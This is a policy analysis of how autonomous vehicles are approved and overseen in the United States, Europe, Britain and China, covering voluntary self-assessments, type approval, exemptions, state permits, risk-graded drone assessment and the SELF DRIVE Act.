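The rise is hard to interpret because the lists of companies differ, and some companies with reports may not have held a California permit. NHTSA's 27 also include two companies that offered only a web page and four whose links no longer worked. Without those six, the 2024 figure falls to 36%.

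Even the published self-assessments are hard to track. Slides from June 2019 on the website of NIST, the American measurement and standards agency, list the 16 then available. By August 2026, NHTSA had removed the links for five of the companies on that list from its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index because they no longer worked. One of the five was Robomart, which was asking NHTSA at the time for permission to use a driverless delivery vehicle that does not meet every federal standard. The index listed 26 self-assessments in all, but none from Tesla, which was planning a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals.

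NHTSA also said in its 2025 notice that it knew of no company that had fully updated its self-assessment. But Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that Uber had filed an updated version with NHTSA. Either the agency did not count this as a full update or its records were incomplete.

Reviews of the reports have been mostly critical. An official from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, told FreightWaves that some were detailed and technical, while others were "marketing brochures". He added that the guidance has no metrics for determining whether a developer has met the safety goals. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* found that other early reports hardly addressed measurable performance. For instance, Nuro, which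 makes delivery vehicles, said that it judged its success by how many lives its products improved, without explaining how to measure this.

These expert readings are not systematic studies of every report, so they don't show how many reports are useful. NHTSA says in its supporting statement that states with permit systems review the reports before allowing tests, although in its 2025 notice it says only that some "may consider" them. NHTSA also uses the reports to prepare for technical meetings with companies, but it does not evaluate or approve them, and it says that listing a report in its index is not an endorsement.

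The NTSB has wanted stronger rules since it investigated the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. One of the safety issues it identified was Uber's inadequate safety culture. NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment before any test on public roads and then check whether the proposed safeguards were adequate. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says that the existing reports have "very limited benefit".

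As NHTSA's deputy administrator, Heidi King defended the voluntary approach on the grounds that nobody had shown a need to regulate, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. That argument made some sense while companies were still testing early designs and nobody knew which rules would work. It is less convincing now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers. But when the NTSB repeated its recommendations during the latest renewal of the voluntary scheme, NHTSA replied that the renewal covered only the scheme as it stood.

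The guidance may finally change, though it will remain voluntary. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, a 2026 speech, NHTSA administrator Morrison announced that the agency would publish new draft chapters and take comments on them for a year. The chapters will cover subjects such as remote assistance, safety management and encounters with emergency services.

### The NHTSA–SAE consortium

NHTSA is also working on binding rules. On 30 July 2026, it announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of SAE International. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the partnership will fund a consortium of experts to gather data for a national performance standard.

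Much of this work is a response to American law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A federal standard therefore needs tests that give the same result whoever runs them. Morrison says that the new UN framework for automated driving is too subjective for this purpose. A manufacturer can't certify that a vehicle drives as safely as a competent and careful human without a test that defines passing, though the requirement may be a sensible goal.

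The consortium therefore prioritises driving competency. For example, a test might require a taxi to approach a construction zone, follow the temporary lane and stay below a set speed without touching a cone. Such a test would be timely because Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, as Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*.

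Developers can tune their systems to pass fixed tests. An autonomous taxi might handle the arrangement of cones used in the test but fail when rain has knocked some over. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing a range of layouts, speeds and lighting conditions and choosing among them for each test. The requirements would remain objective, but a pass would be evidence only of how the system performs within that range.

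Morrison says the consortium may also develop repeatable ways to measure good driving in normal conditions, along with early indicators of crash risk. Hard braking is one possible indicator. It happens far more often than fatal crashes, so it could give useful results after far fewer miles. But researchers would first have to show that it predicts crashes, because a taxi that drives cautiously might brake hard more often than a less safe one that fails to detect hazards.

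The schedule is tight. Morrison wants competency standards within the first year, and Stillman reports that NHTSA hopes to complete its rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about six months before the consortium's three years are up. *View Rule*, the government's entry for the planned regulation, lists only an advance notice for October 2026, which asks for comments before the agency proposes a rule. The consortium will have less than $1.7 million a year of the announced money, so it will probably depend on companies for much of its data and expertise.

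### The trade-offs in practice

Standards committees can sometimes move faster than lawmakers. SAE published J3134, which covers marker lamps, in 2019, seven years before NHTSA proposed similar requirements. The machine-learning specification that became ISO/PAS 8800 was still a project at BSI when Adler and Klaes wrote for KAN in about 2022, and ISO published it about two years later. But voluntary measures can also become outdated. NHTSA left its 2017 guidance in place for nine years while driverless taxis went from trials to millions of miles a week.

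Expertise is a stronger reason to involve companies. They have the vehicles and the operating data, and their engineers have often seen failures that an official would not think to ask about. Morrison is probably right that NHTSA would write worse competency requirements without their help.

The companies also know which requirements would be expensive for them. The law firm Hunton (2026) tells its clients that the new consortium is "industry's opportunity to define standards for NHTSA" instead of waiting for the agency to impose them. The AVSC, whose known members are mostly vehicle developers, belongs to the same SAE affiliate that will run the consortium. Companies therefore have both an opportunity and a reason to weaken standards, though this doesn't show that they have done so.

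Small operators and the public have less influence. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an association of independent truck drivers asked for policies that do not rest on "unverified assurances from industry", in a letter sent several months before NHTSA announced the consortium. NHTSA could respond by giving road users' groups and independent researchers seats on the consortium, paying for their time, and publishing the test data.

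Public consultation can also raise points that a committee has missed. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that one person responding to the marker-lamp proposal warned that drivers might cut in front of a vehicle if they knew it would yield. A committee that considered only the lamp's colour and brightness could overlook how people would respond to it. But consultation usually comes after experts have written most of the text, when major changes are harder.

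Paywalls make outside scrutiny harder still. The twelve parts of ISO 26262 together cost well over a thousand Swiss francs, a small expense for a carmaker but one that might burden an injured cyclist who wants to check a claim of compliance. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two campaign groups access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The court reasoned that such standards form part of EU law and the public has an overriding interest in knowing what the law requires. The AVSC's free guidance shows that specialists can sometimes pay for the work without charging readers, though its members may expect influence in return.

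Lack of enforcement is the most serious weakness of the American self-assessments. NHTSA imposes no penalty on companies that decline to write one, leave out inconvenient information or let their assessment go out of date. Making publication compulsory would solve only part of the problem, because a company could still publish marketing material. The NTSB's proposal is better because it would also require NHTSA to evaluate each assessment.

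IIHS, the insurers' research body, has suggested a less burdensome measure that would help even if reports remained voluntary. Each company would be asked to state where it will publish its crash and mileage data, so that outsiders could calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors too. NHTSA declined to add this request when it renewed the scheme in 2025, saying that changes to the guidance were outside the scope of the renewal. It is now rewriting that guidance, so this reason no longer applies.

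## How systems get permission to operate

In some countries a public authority has to accept the safety case before a self-driving taxi can go on the road, while in others the developer decides alone and answers for the decision later. Suppose the fictional taxi from the safety-case example has no steering wheel or pedals, and its developer wants to carry paying passengers in Europe, the United States, Britain and China. The vehicle and its software are the same in all four places, but who the developer has to persuade, and of what, varies.

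### Type approval under the UN rules

Under type approval, an authority examines a design before the manufacturer may sell it, and approval then covers every vehicle that matches the design. The relevant text for the taxi is UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 together with Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

The two documents have largely the same technical content but exist separately because governments belong to different treaties. Parties to a 1958 agreement, including Japan, Britain and the EU countries, can approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals, and Regulation No. 185 gives them a procedure for doing so. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which sets common technical requirements without mutual recognition of approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party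 to the 1998 agreement should start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt it.

The two documents also take effect differently. The forum's vote established the global regulation, but it binds nobody until a country writes it into national law. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. The British government's estimate of early 2027 was therefore right, and the "roughly one month" given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* was wrong for this regulation.

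The taxi's developer has to satisfy the authority on three main points before the taxi can be sold. It needs an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for finding, controlling and reviewing risks from development until the last taxi leaves service. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, then look for a release that person has stopped.

The developer also has to show that its test environments are credible. Shoosmiths, a British law firm, notes that no single method is enough, so the evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The authority could refuse simulated results if the simulated sensors don't match the real ones.

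Finally, the developer submits a safety case for a stated operational design domain. According to Sidley, the description of that domain must cover geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the taxi will meet. The authority assesses the argument and can ask for demonstrations or more tests. It may also run its own confirmatory tests, which the January draft left up to each country. An examiner who doubted the assumption about reflective clothing, for example, could test it by putting a dummy in a black coat on an unlit track.

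Besides the benchmark of a competent and careful driver, the text mostly sets general performance requirements, such as the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, objects that no driving system could meet an absolute rule about collisions, since sensors get dirty and other people behave unpredictably. It also complains that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough. Despite these objections, the group supported adoption of the global regulation.

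Developers need to know how long a review will take and how to appeal, and the Alliance found neither in the draft. But its claim that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth seems too strong. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Japan reviewed safety-case documents, a hazard analysis and backup hardware before it approved a Honda in 2021 that could drive itself but might ask a person to take over. A taxi without manual controls is harder to assess, and few authorities have people who can do it.

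Mutual recognition makes good use of those few people. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive an approval would need the same competence as the one that grants it. The British representative said they would not, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But a weak review in one country could put a flawed taxi on sale in many others. Mutual recognition also gives developers a reason to apply where the review is easiest to pass.

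Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 covers the evidence manufacturers should provide, and GlobalAutoRegs also lists a Japanese proposal to consider whether systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task need separate requirements. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of a crash. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

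Approving the vehicle and deciding where it may operate are separate steps. In Germany, for instance, the developer must also get approval for the area where the taxis will work. An authority could accept the taxi's design and still refuse a route that crosses a busy tram junction.

### Self-certification in the United States

An American carmaker certifies that a new model meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover such things as brakes, lamps and crash protection, and then sells it without needing federal approval. NHTSA can buy and test a car, investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, but only after the car is on sale.

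None of those standards tests how well a computer drives. A company that adds a driving system to an ordinary car and keeps the steering wheel and pedals can therefore satisfy federal law without seeking NHTSA's approval or showing the agency any evidence that the system detects pedestrians.

The invented taxi is in a more awkward position because it has no controls. Many standards were written for vehicles with a human driver, who needs mirrors, a clear windscreen and a brake pedal. The developer could argue that such requirements don't apply to a vehicle without a driver. Zoox, an Amazon company that makes a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, made this argument and certified its vehicles itself, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Zoox told the agency in a letter that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards.

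The dispute ended in August 2025, when Zoox agreed to drop its claims of compliance and NHTSA gave it an exemption for research and demonstrations, the first for an American-made robotaxi of this kind, according to Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025). NHTSA limited the exemption to specific listed vehicles and barred Zoox from selling them or charging for rides.

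NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. When a company certifies such a vehicle without an exemption, the agency has to decide whether each standard written for vehicles with a human driver still applies. The investigation doesn't mean that Tesla broke a rule, and a ruling on certification wouldn't show whether the car drives safely.

### The Zoox exemption

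Zoox needed a second, commercial exemption to charge passengers. NHTSA (2025) announced that it had received the application on 25 September 2025 and said it might ask for more information. NHTSA (2026) invited public comments on 11 March, including suggestions for conditions, and granted the application on 30 July. The process took about ten months.

The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, mirrors and brakes. NHTSA granted it on the grounds that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Zoox therefore had to show that its vehicle compensated for the features it lacked, for example that cameras and sensors detect what a driver would have seen in a mirror.

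An NHTSA exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Hunton says the exemption process is good for proving a concept but limits scale. The limit isn't very tight for a new service, since the two-year total of 5,000 vehicles would exceed the 3,000 that Waymo reported in February 2026. It would matter more to a company that wanted to sell driverless cars to the public.

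The exemption limits how Zoox can use those vehicles. Under an "enhanced oversight condition", NHTSA issues operational authorisations and can widen them as the technology matures. For the invented taxi, an authorisation might begin with dry streets in daylight and add unlit roads only after the developer had tested its detector on dark clothing. This is useful because a vehicle may be ready for some conditions long before others. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes that Zoox had recently recalled its software over how the vehicles drove in heavy smoke.

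Zoox needs federal permission because its vehicle lacks ordinary equipment such as a steering wheel, and NHTSA has used that permission to supervise how the vehicle drives. A company with an equally untested driving system in an ordinary car would not face this supervision. If the danger lies mainly in the software, a steering wheel that nobody uses is a poor reason to exempt a company from review.

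NHTSA has also changed its rules so that an exemption can cover vehicles built before it was granted, as Hunton explains. A developer can now build its fleet while it waits for a decision. This shortens the delay, but officials may find it harder to refuse a company that has already built hundreds of taxis.

### State permits and California's mileage thresholds

Federal permission covers the vehicle, and the states decide whether it may operate on their roads. Ahsan and colleagues compared the rules in nine states and the District of Columbia as they stood in January 2026. The table shows what the taxi's developer would have needed to do in some of these jurisdictions.

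| State | Before driverless service | Power of the state |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina and Georgia | Certify compliance, register the taxis and insure them | No review specific to driverless vehicles |
| Arizona | Also file a plan for dealing with the police, and declare that the taxi obeys traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition | May suspend or restrict operation |
| Texas | Obtain an authorisation, with safety documents, a recording device and information for emergency services | May withhold or withdraw it |
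| California | Obtain permits from two agencies | May refuse each permit, limit it or withdraw it |

As part of its requirements, Washington state asks developers for their most recent voluntary safety self-assessment, which NHTSA treats as optional. The District of Columbia still required a person behind the wheel, which would have ruled out the hypothetical taxi.

Ahsan and colleagues sort these rules into three groups by the work they create for officials: basic legal compliance, self-certification with some administrative oversight, and permits. States don't always fit neatly into one group. For example, Ahsan and colleagues place Pennsylvania among the permit states, but their own detailed table describes its system as self-certification with elaborate guidelines.

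California's system is the most demanding. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first permits testing with a safety driver, then testing without one, and then deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission separately permits passenger services. For full deployment, according to Ahsan and colleagues, the commission requires the DMV permit, at least 30 days of earlier testing on Californian roads, a description of the operational design domain, and plans for passenger safety and for dealing with collisions and the police. The developer must return to the commission before changing that domain or offering shared rides.

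The DMV's April 2026 rules add mileage thresholds to these stages. The department's draft from a year earlier set them at 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries. The developer would have to drive that far with a safety driver before testing without one, and the same distance again before deployment. Because the taxi has no steering wheel, the developer would probably drive the supervised miles in a different car with the same sensors and software, and would have to show that the two vehicles behave alike.

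Ten test cars that each drove 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 50 days. If they had no crashes, their true rate could still be as high as 60 crashes per million miles, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for road deaths. Human drivers in the cities that IIHS studied had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, so a taxi fifteen times as dangerous could have passed without a crash. The developer would need almost 740,000 miles without a crash to show that it had matched the human rate.

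The thresholds still screen out immature systems. If a taxi brakes for shadows or can't find its way round roadworks, the fault will probably show up within 50,000 miles, while a trained person is there to intervene. But the DMV would be wrong to treat meeting the thresholds as evidence that a system is as safe as a human driver.

### Britain and China

In Britain, the taxi would need authorisation from ministers under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* as well as type approval. A company would have to take responsibility for how the taxi drives, and show that the company is of good repute and has enough money to meet its obligations. Because nobody in the taxi could take over, a licensed operator would have to look after each journey, such as by responding to breakdowns. Ministers could refuse authorisation if they doubted the taxi's driving, and a regulator could refuse a licence to an operator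 with too few staff to help stranded passengers.

The government says it aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Ministers can allow pilots before then by using the Act's permits for passenger services. A permit for a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The local authority could therefore block a pilot that the national government wanted.

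China also combines national and local decisions. Ahsan and colleagues describe mandatory scenario tests, driving on closed tracks and public roads, cybersecurity reviews and real-time data access for regulators, with pilot zones in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that its regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. Much of the invented taxi's European safety case might therefore be reusable in China, but the taxi would also have to pass tests that the UN text does not specify.

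Chinese officials can approve a system for a narrow use first. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved two car models that drive themselves on specified roads but need a person ready to take over. One could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h, the other at up to 80 km/h. Ahsan and colleagues credit China with fast progress and extensive testing, but criticise opaque decisions and differences between cities. A foreign developer might struggle to find out why it was refused approval.

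### A drone flight graded by risk

Under the routes above, the requirements are much the same for every driverless car, whether it carries families at 60 km/h or groceries at 25 km/h. Aviation authorities in Europe and Britain instead grade drone flights by risk, using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of regulators called JARUS. SORA scores the danger to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and the scores determine how much evidence the operator must provide. The example below uses version 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024.

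Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines with a drone that follows its route automatically, beyond the pilot's sight. The drone has a wingspan of 2 m and a top speed of 30 m/s, and it flies 100 m above the ground. The most densely populated part of its route has 400 people per square kilometre.

Ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people it could fall on. For a drone of this size, the score is 4 below 50 people per square kilometre, 5 below 500 and 6 below 5,000. This flight starts with a score of 5.

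The company fits a parachute that opens if the drone loses control. If the company can show that the parachute removes about 90% of the danger to people below, the score falls from 5 to 4.

Air risk depends on how likely the drone is to meet another aircraft. The classes run from *a*, where an encounter is very unlikely, to *d*. A flight below about 150 m over the countryside, outside controlled airspace and away from airports, is in class *b*. The company has to reduce the remaining collision risk by about a third, perhaps with a receiver that detects signals from nearby aircraft.

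The method then uses a table to combine the two scores into an assurance level from I to VI. This flight needs level III. The next table compares this flight with others by the same drone over emptier and busier places.

| Place | People per km² | Ground score with parachute | Air risk class | Assurance level | Acceptable loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 30 | 3 | *b* | II | Once in 100 hours |
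| Villages | 400 | 4 | *b* | III | Once in 1,000 hours |
| Suburb | 3,000 | 5 | *c* | IV | Once in 10,000 hours |

To support any of these figures with 95% confidence, the company would need to fly about three times as many hours without losing control, or 3,000 hours for the villages. It doesn't have to rely on flight hours alone. The method also sets safety objectives for things such as maintenance, crew training and drone design, and requires stronger evidence as the level rises. For an objective that needs low assurance, the company only has to declare that it complies. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, and high assurance requires a competent third party to check it.

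The company must also consider what happens if the drone leaves its planned area. A drone flying over empty fields might need a reliable way to end its flight if there is a football stadium nearby. The aviation authority reviews the assessment and can refuse the flight or approve it with limits.

The company could therefore make its case by gathering more evidence, fitting a better parachute or moving the route away from the villages. But a better parachute would not lower the level for the suburban flight, because an air risk in class *c* alone requires at least level IV. The company would have to reduce the risk from other aircraft, perhaps by arranging for them to stay out of the area.

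The scores depend on the accuracy of the information behind them. A population map may show 30 people per square kilometre on a day when 3,000 people are attending a village fair. The method also does not make a learned function easier to verify. If the drone's vision system confuses power lines with branches, the operator still has to discover this and estimate how often it will happen. SORA's advantage is that it directs the most demanding checks to the flights where a mistake would do the most harm.

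Regulators could grade driverless vehicles in a similar way. They might require less evidence for a slow delivery vehicle with no passengers than for a taxi that uses fast roads at night. Grading would be harder than for drones, because a road vehicle is almost always close to people and its danger depends heavily on what it does at each junction.

### Comparing delay, cost and the errors each route catches

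The table compares the routes as the taxi's developer and its regulators would experience them. The drone method appears as a possible model.

| Route | Delay before service | Main cost to the developer | Expertise the regulator needs | When someone outside could catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN type approval | Length of review not fixed in the draft | Audits, tests and a full safety case | High in the authority that grants approval | Before sale |
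| Self-certification | None at federal level | Its own tests | Little before sale, much in an investigation | Mostly after sale |
| Zoox's exemption | About ten months | Application and continuing conditions | High for as long as the exemption lasts | Before each wider authorisation |
| California's permits | Two mileage thresholds and reviews by two agencies | Test fleet, safety drivers and paperwork | High, in two agencies | During supervised testing and at each stage |
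| Risk-graded assessment | Longer for riskier uses | Rises with the assurance level | Concentrated on riskier uses | Before the authority approves the use |

Self-certification is clearly the quickest way to put a driverless taxi into service. Doing so sooner prevents casualties only if the taxi is safer than human drivers, and no one except the developer has to agree that it is before passengers ride in it.

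The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that extensive documentation could freeze a design and slow improvements. It also warns that American lawyers could demand the safety case after a crash and use it against the manufacturer. This might lead engineers to write less frankly about their doubts, which reviewers need to know about. The Alliance would prefer NHTSA to audit documents without having to approve them before deployment. That would be quicker, but an audit after launch could find a fault too late.

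How much a review catches depends on the reviewer. Suppose the taxi still can't stop in time for someone in a soaked black coat, and meets such a person, at a distance where the fault matters, once every 200,000 miles. The chance of at least one such encounter in 50,000 miles with a safety driver is

$$1 - e^{-50{,}000/200{,}000} \approx 22\%.$$

There would therefore be a 78% chance that the cars reach driverless testing without meeting the situation that reveals the fault. The fault might then appear in the next 50,000 miles, when nobody would be at the wheel to brake. An examiner could find it in an afternoon by asking why the safety case assumes that clothing reflects 10% of the light, but would miss it if they only checked that the case had a section on pedestrians.

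This is a good reason to fund expert reviewers as well as test miles. It also makes a weak approval system worse than it looks, because an official certificate may reassure the public even if officials didn't understand what they approved. A regulator that can't yet judge the whole safety case could first allow a small fleet in easy conditions, as NHTSA can with Zoox, and require better evidence before allowing more.

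There is little direct evidence about which route prevents the most harm. Ahsan and colleagues compare procedures and workloads, not crash rates. Waymo's record can't settle the question either. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was further below the human rate in Phoenix, where Arizona requires no permit, than in San Francisco, where California requires several. The two cities have different roads, and Waymo probably takes similar care in both. A fairer test would compare several developers of varying quality under each kind of rule.

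Regulators can miss a hazard when they grant a permit, but they can suspend the permit once the hazard appears, as California did with Cruise. On 10 August 2023, the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. Reviews by the commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had not prevented this. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, taking its driverless taxis off California's roads without waiting for a federal recall.

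## Who checks the developer's claims

An examiner could find the fault with the black coat by asking one good question. Whether anyone asks it depends on who the examiner works for, what they are allowed to see, and what they can do if the answer is unsatisfactory. The examiner could work for the developer's own safety team, a private firm the developer hires, a state-licensed body, or the regulator.

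### Four possible checkers

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Almost everything, from the first design onward | Knows this system best | Low, because the managers who want to launch also set its pay | Whatever those managers grant |
| Private assessor the developer pays | What the contract allows | Often high, with experience of several developers | Limited, because the developer can hire someone else next time | None beyond refusing to sign |
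| Body licensed by the state | What the law and the contract allow | The state can set a minimum | Better, though the developer often still chooses and pays it | Strong if nobody may sell without its certificate |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand, if it knows what to ask for | Varies, and specialists are scarce | Usually the highest, though politicians may press it | Strongest where it can refuse, suspend or recall |

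The taxi developer's safety team could look through the raw lidar data and notice that every test dummy wore pale clothes, but a manager who has promised a launch date could overrule them. A hired assessor has less to fear from that manager, but the contract may only require checking that the safety case covers every topic in a standard. The assessor could approve the section on pedestrians without checking what the dummies wore.

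Licensing auditors doesn't by itself ensure that they catch false claims. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone for years, while TÜV Rheinland, a German auditor licensed as a "notified body", audited its quality system. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or test the implants. New EU rules on medical devices, adopted the same year, require at least one unannounced audit every five years.

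### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Federal law doesn't require any of these outsiders to review a driving system before an American developer launches it in an ordinary car. In January 2026, Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, published a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would at least require a safety case. The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), dated 8 February.

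Under this text, a manufacturer could not sell an automated driving system without first developing a safety case for it. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to write a standard that requires a case for each version of the system. The manufacturer would have to hand over the case only "upon request". The bill does not require manufacturers to submit their cases to NHTSA routinely, although Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that they would submit them. The bill also does not require NHTSA to approve a case or an independent assessor to read one.

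The case would have to describe the system, its operational design domain, its hazard analyses and "the acceptance criteria used by the manufacturer". The manufacturer would therefore both decide how safe the system must be and judge whether it had met that standard. It could choose whether to describe its safety management system, its control of software changes and its monitoring of vehicles in use. The version that Latta introduced three days earlier, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), did not list these elements. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has since asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory, in a July letter quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

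The wording of the safety test also changed between the two versions, but the test is much the same. The earlier text called for a case that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk". In the later one, the test is whether the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety", and existing federal law already defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk.

Once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, no state could prohibit it from selling the vehicle. States would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, insurance and congestion, and over aspects of operation unrelated to the system's design or performance. California's permits would probably lead to litigation. They restrict where a vehicle may operate rather than whether a company may sell it, but the state grants them partly on how well the system drives. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose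 a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the January draft, suggests that states might still be able to revoke an existing operating licence.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters can fairly say that the bill adds a safeguard where federal law has none. NHTSA could demand a safety case whenever it had doubts, and seek civil penalties from a manufacturer that had not written one. The agency would keep its power to order recalls, and injured people could still sue. A developer would also have a reason to write its safety case carefully, because an investigator might read it.

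They also want a single set of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) argues that the draft would prevent a patchwork of state regulation and make the Transportation Department complete crucial rules on the vehicles' design and safety. Without uniform rules, a company that runs lorries from Texas to California would have to satisfy every state on the route. Quick deployment would also save lives if the vehicles are safer than human drivers.

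Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, made the best-known criticism. Brooks (2026) told a House subcommittee that the safety case was a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He objected above all that this private document would displace state law even though no federal standard for safe driving existed to replace it. He also feared that states would lose their powers over insurance and traffic. The February text protects those powers, but it doesn't address his point about manufacturers grading themselves.

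The truckers' association OOIDA made a similar complaint about the later bill. According to Land Line's *Don’t take the driverless trucking company’s word for it, OOIDA says* (2026), the association objected that companies could put 80,000-pound lorries on the road without the government verifying, or perhaps even receiving, their safety cases.

Even a regulator who asked for the safety case might struggle to reject it. American vehicle standards must be "stated in objective terms", and courts enforce this strictly. Sidley points out that the draft's list of required driving skills uses words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". If NHTSA said the taxi did not respond appropriately to people in dark clothes, the developer could reply that no rule defined an appropriate response. NHTSA could still investigate the fault as a defect, if it knew about it.

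It is reasonable for a federal safety check to replace 50 state ones, but the critics are right on the central point that, under this bill, a state would lose power as soon as a safety case existed, even if nobody outside the company had read it. Filing every case before launch would be an easy improvement, though a filed case can also go unread. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) would go further and require the developer to show that its case had passed an audit by qualified, independent auditors. Koopman (2023), the safety engineer who criticised average-risk criteria, told Congress that independent assessment should work alongside regulators and public courts.

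### Where the two bills stand

Neither the SELF DRIVE Act nor the truck bill is law. A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted against it, although she said she still expected the parties to agree on a law. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement by mid-June.

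The full House has not passed the driverless-truck provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act either. Its Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the $580 billion transport bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. The provisions would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. Unlike the SELF DRIVE Act, they would set an acceptance criterion that the manufacturer does not choose. Manufacturers would also have to give their arguments and evidence to the Transportation Secretary, according to *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* (Cannon, 2026).

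The truck bill would also require a person on board any truck carrying hazardous materials that need warning placards. A committee including unions, insurers, police and safety advocates would recommend further rules, giving outsiders a say in the standard. However, Peters and colleagues describe no requirement for an independent assessor to check each safety case.

The bill never reached the House floor. Congress will probably extend the current transport law beyond 11 December 2026 and leave a long-term bill to the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* Unpassed bills lapse at that point, so someone would have to reintroduce both bills. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the likely new chair of the transportation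 committee, does not want to start over, while campaigners want him to abandon the bill. The truck provisions therefore have a better chance of returning than the SELF DRIVE Act, which barely cleared a subcommittee.

### What the aviation regulator delegated to Boeing

America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has far stronger powers than NHTSA. It must certify an airliner's design before anyone can carry passengers in it. But it has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some manufacturers appoint employees who check compliance on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them.

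When certification of the Boeing 737 MAX began, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, as the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020. Delegating routine items makes sense because it lets a regulator concentrate on new or dangerous ones, but the manufacturer usually knows before the regulator which items those are.

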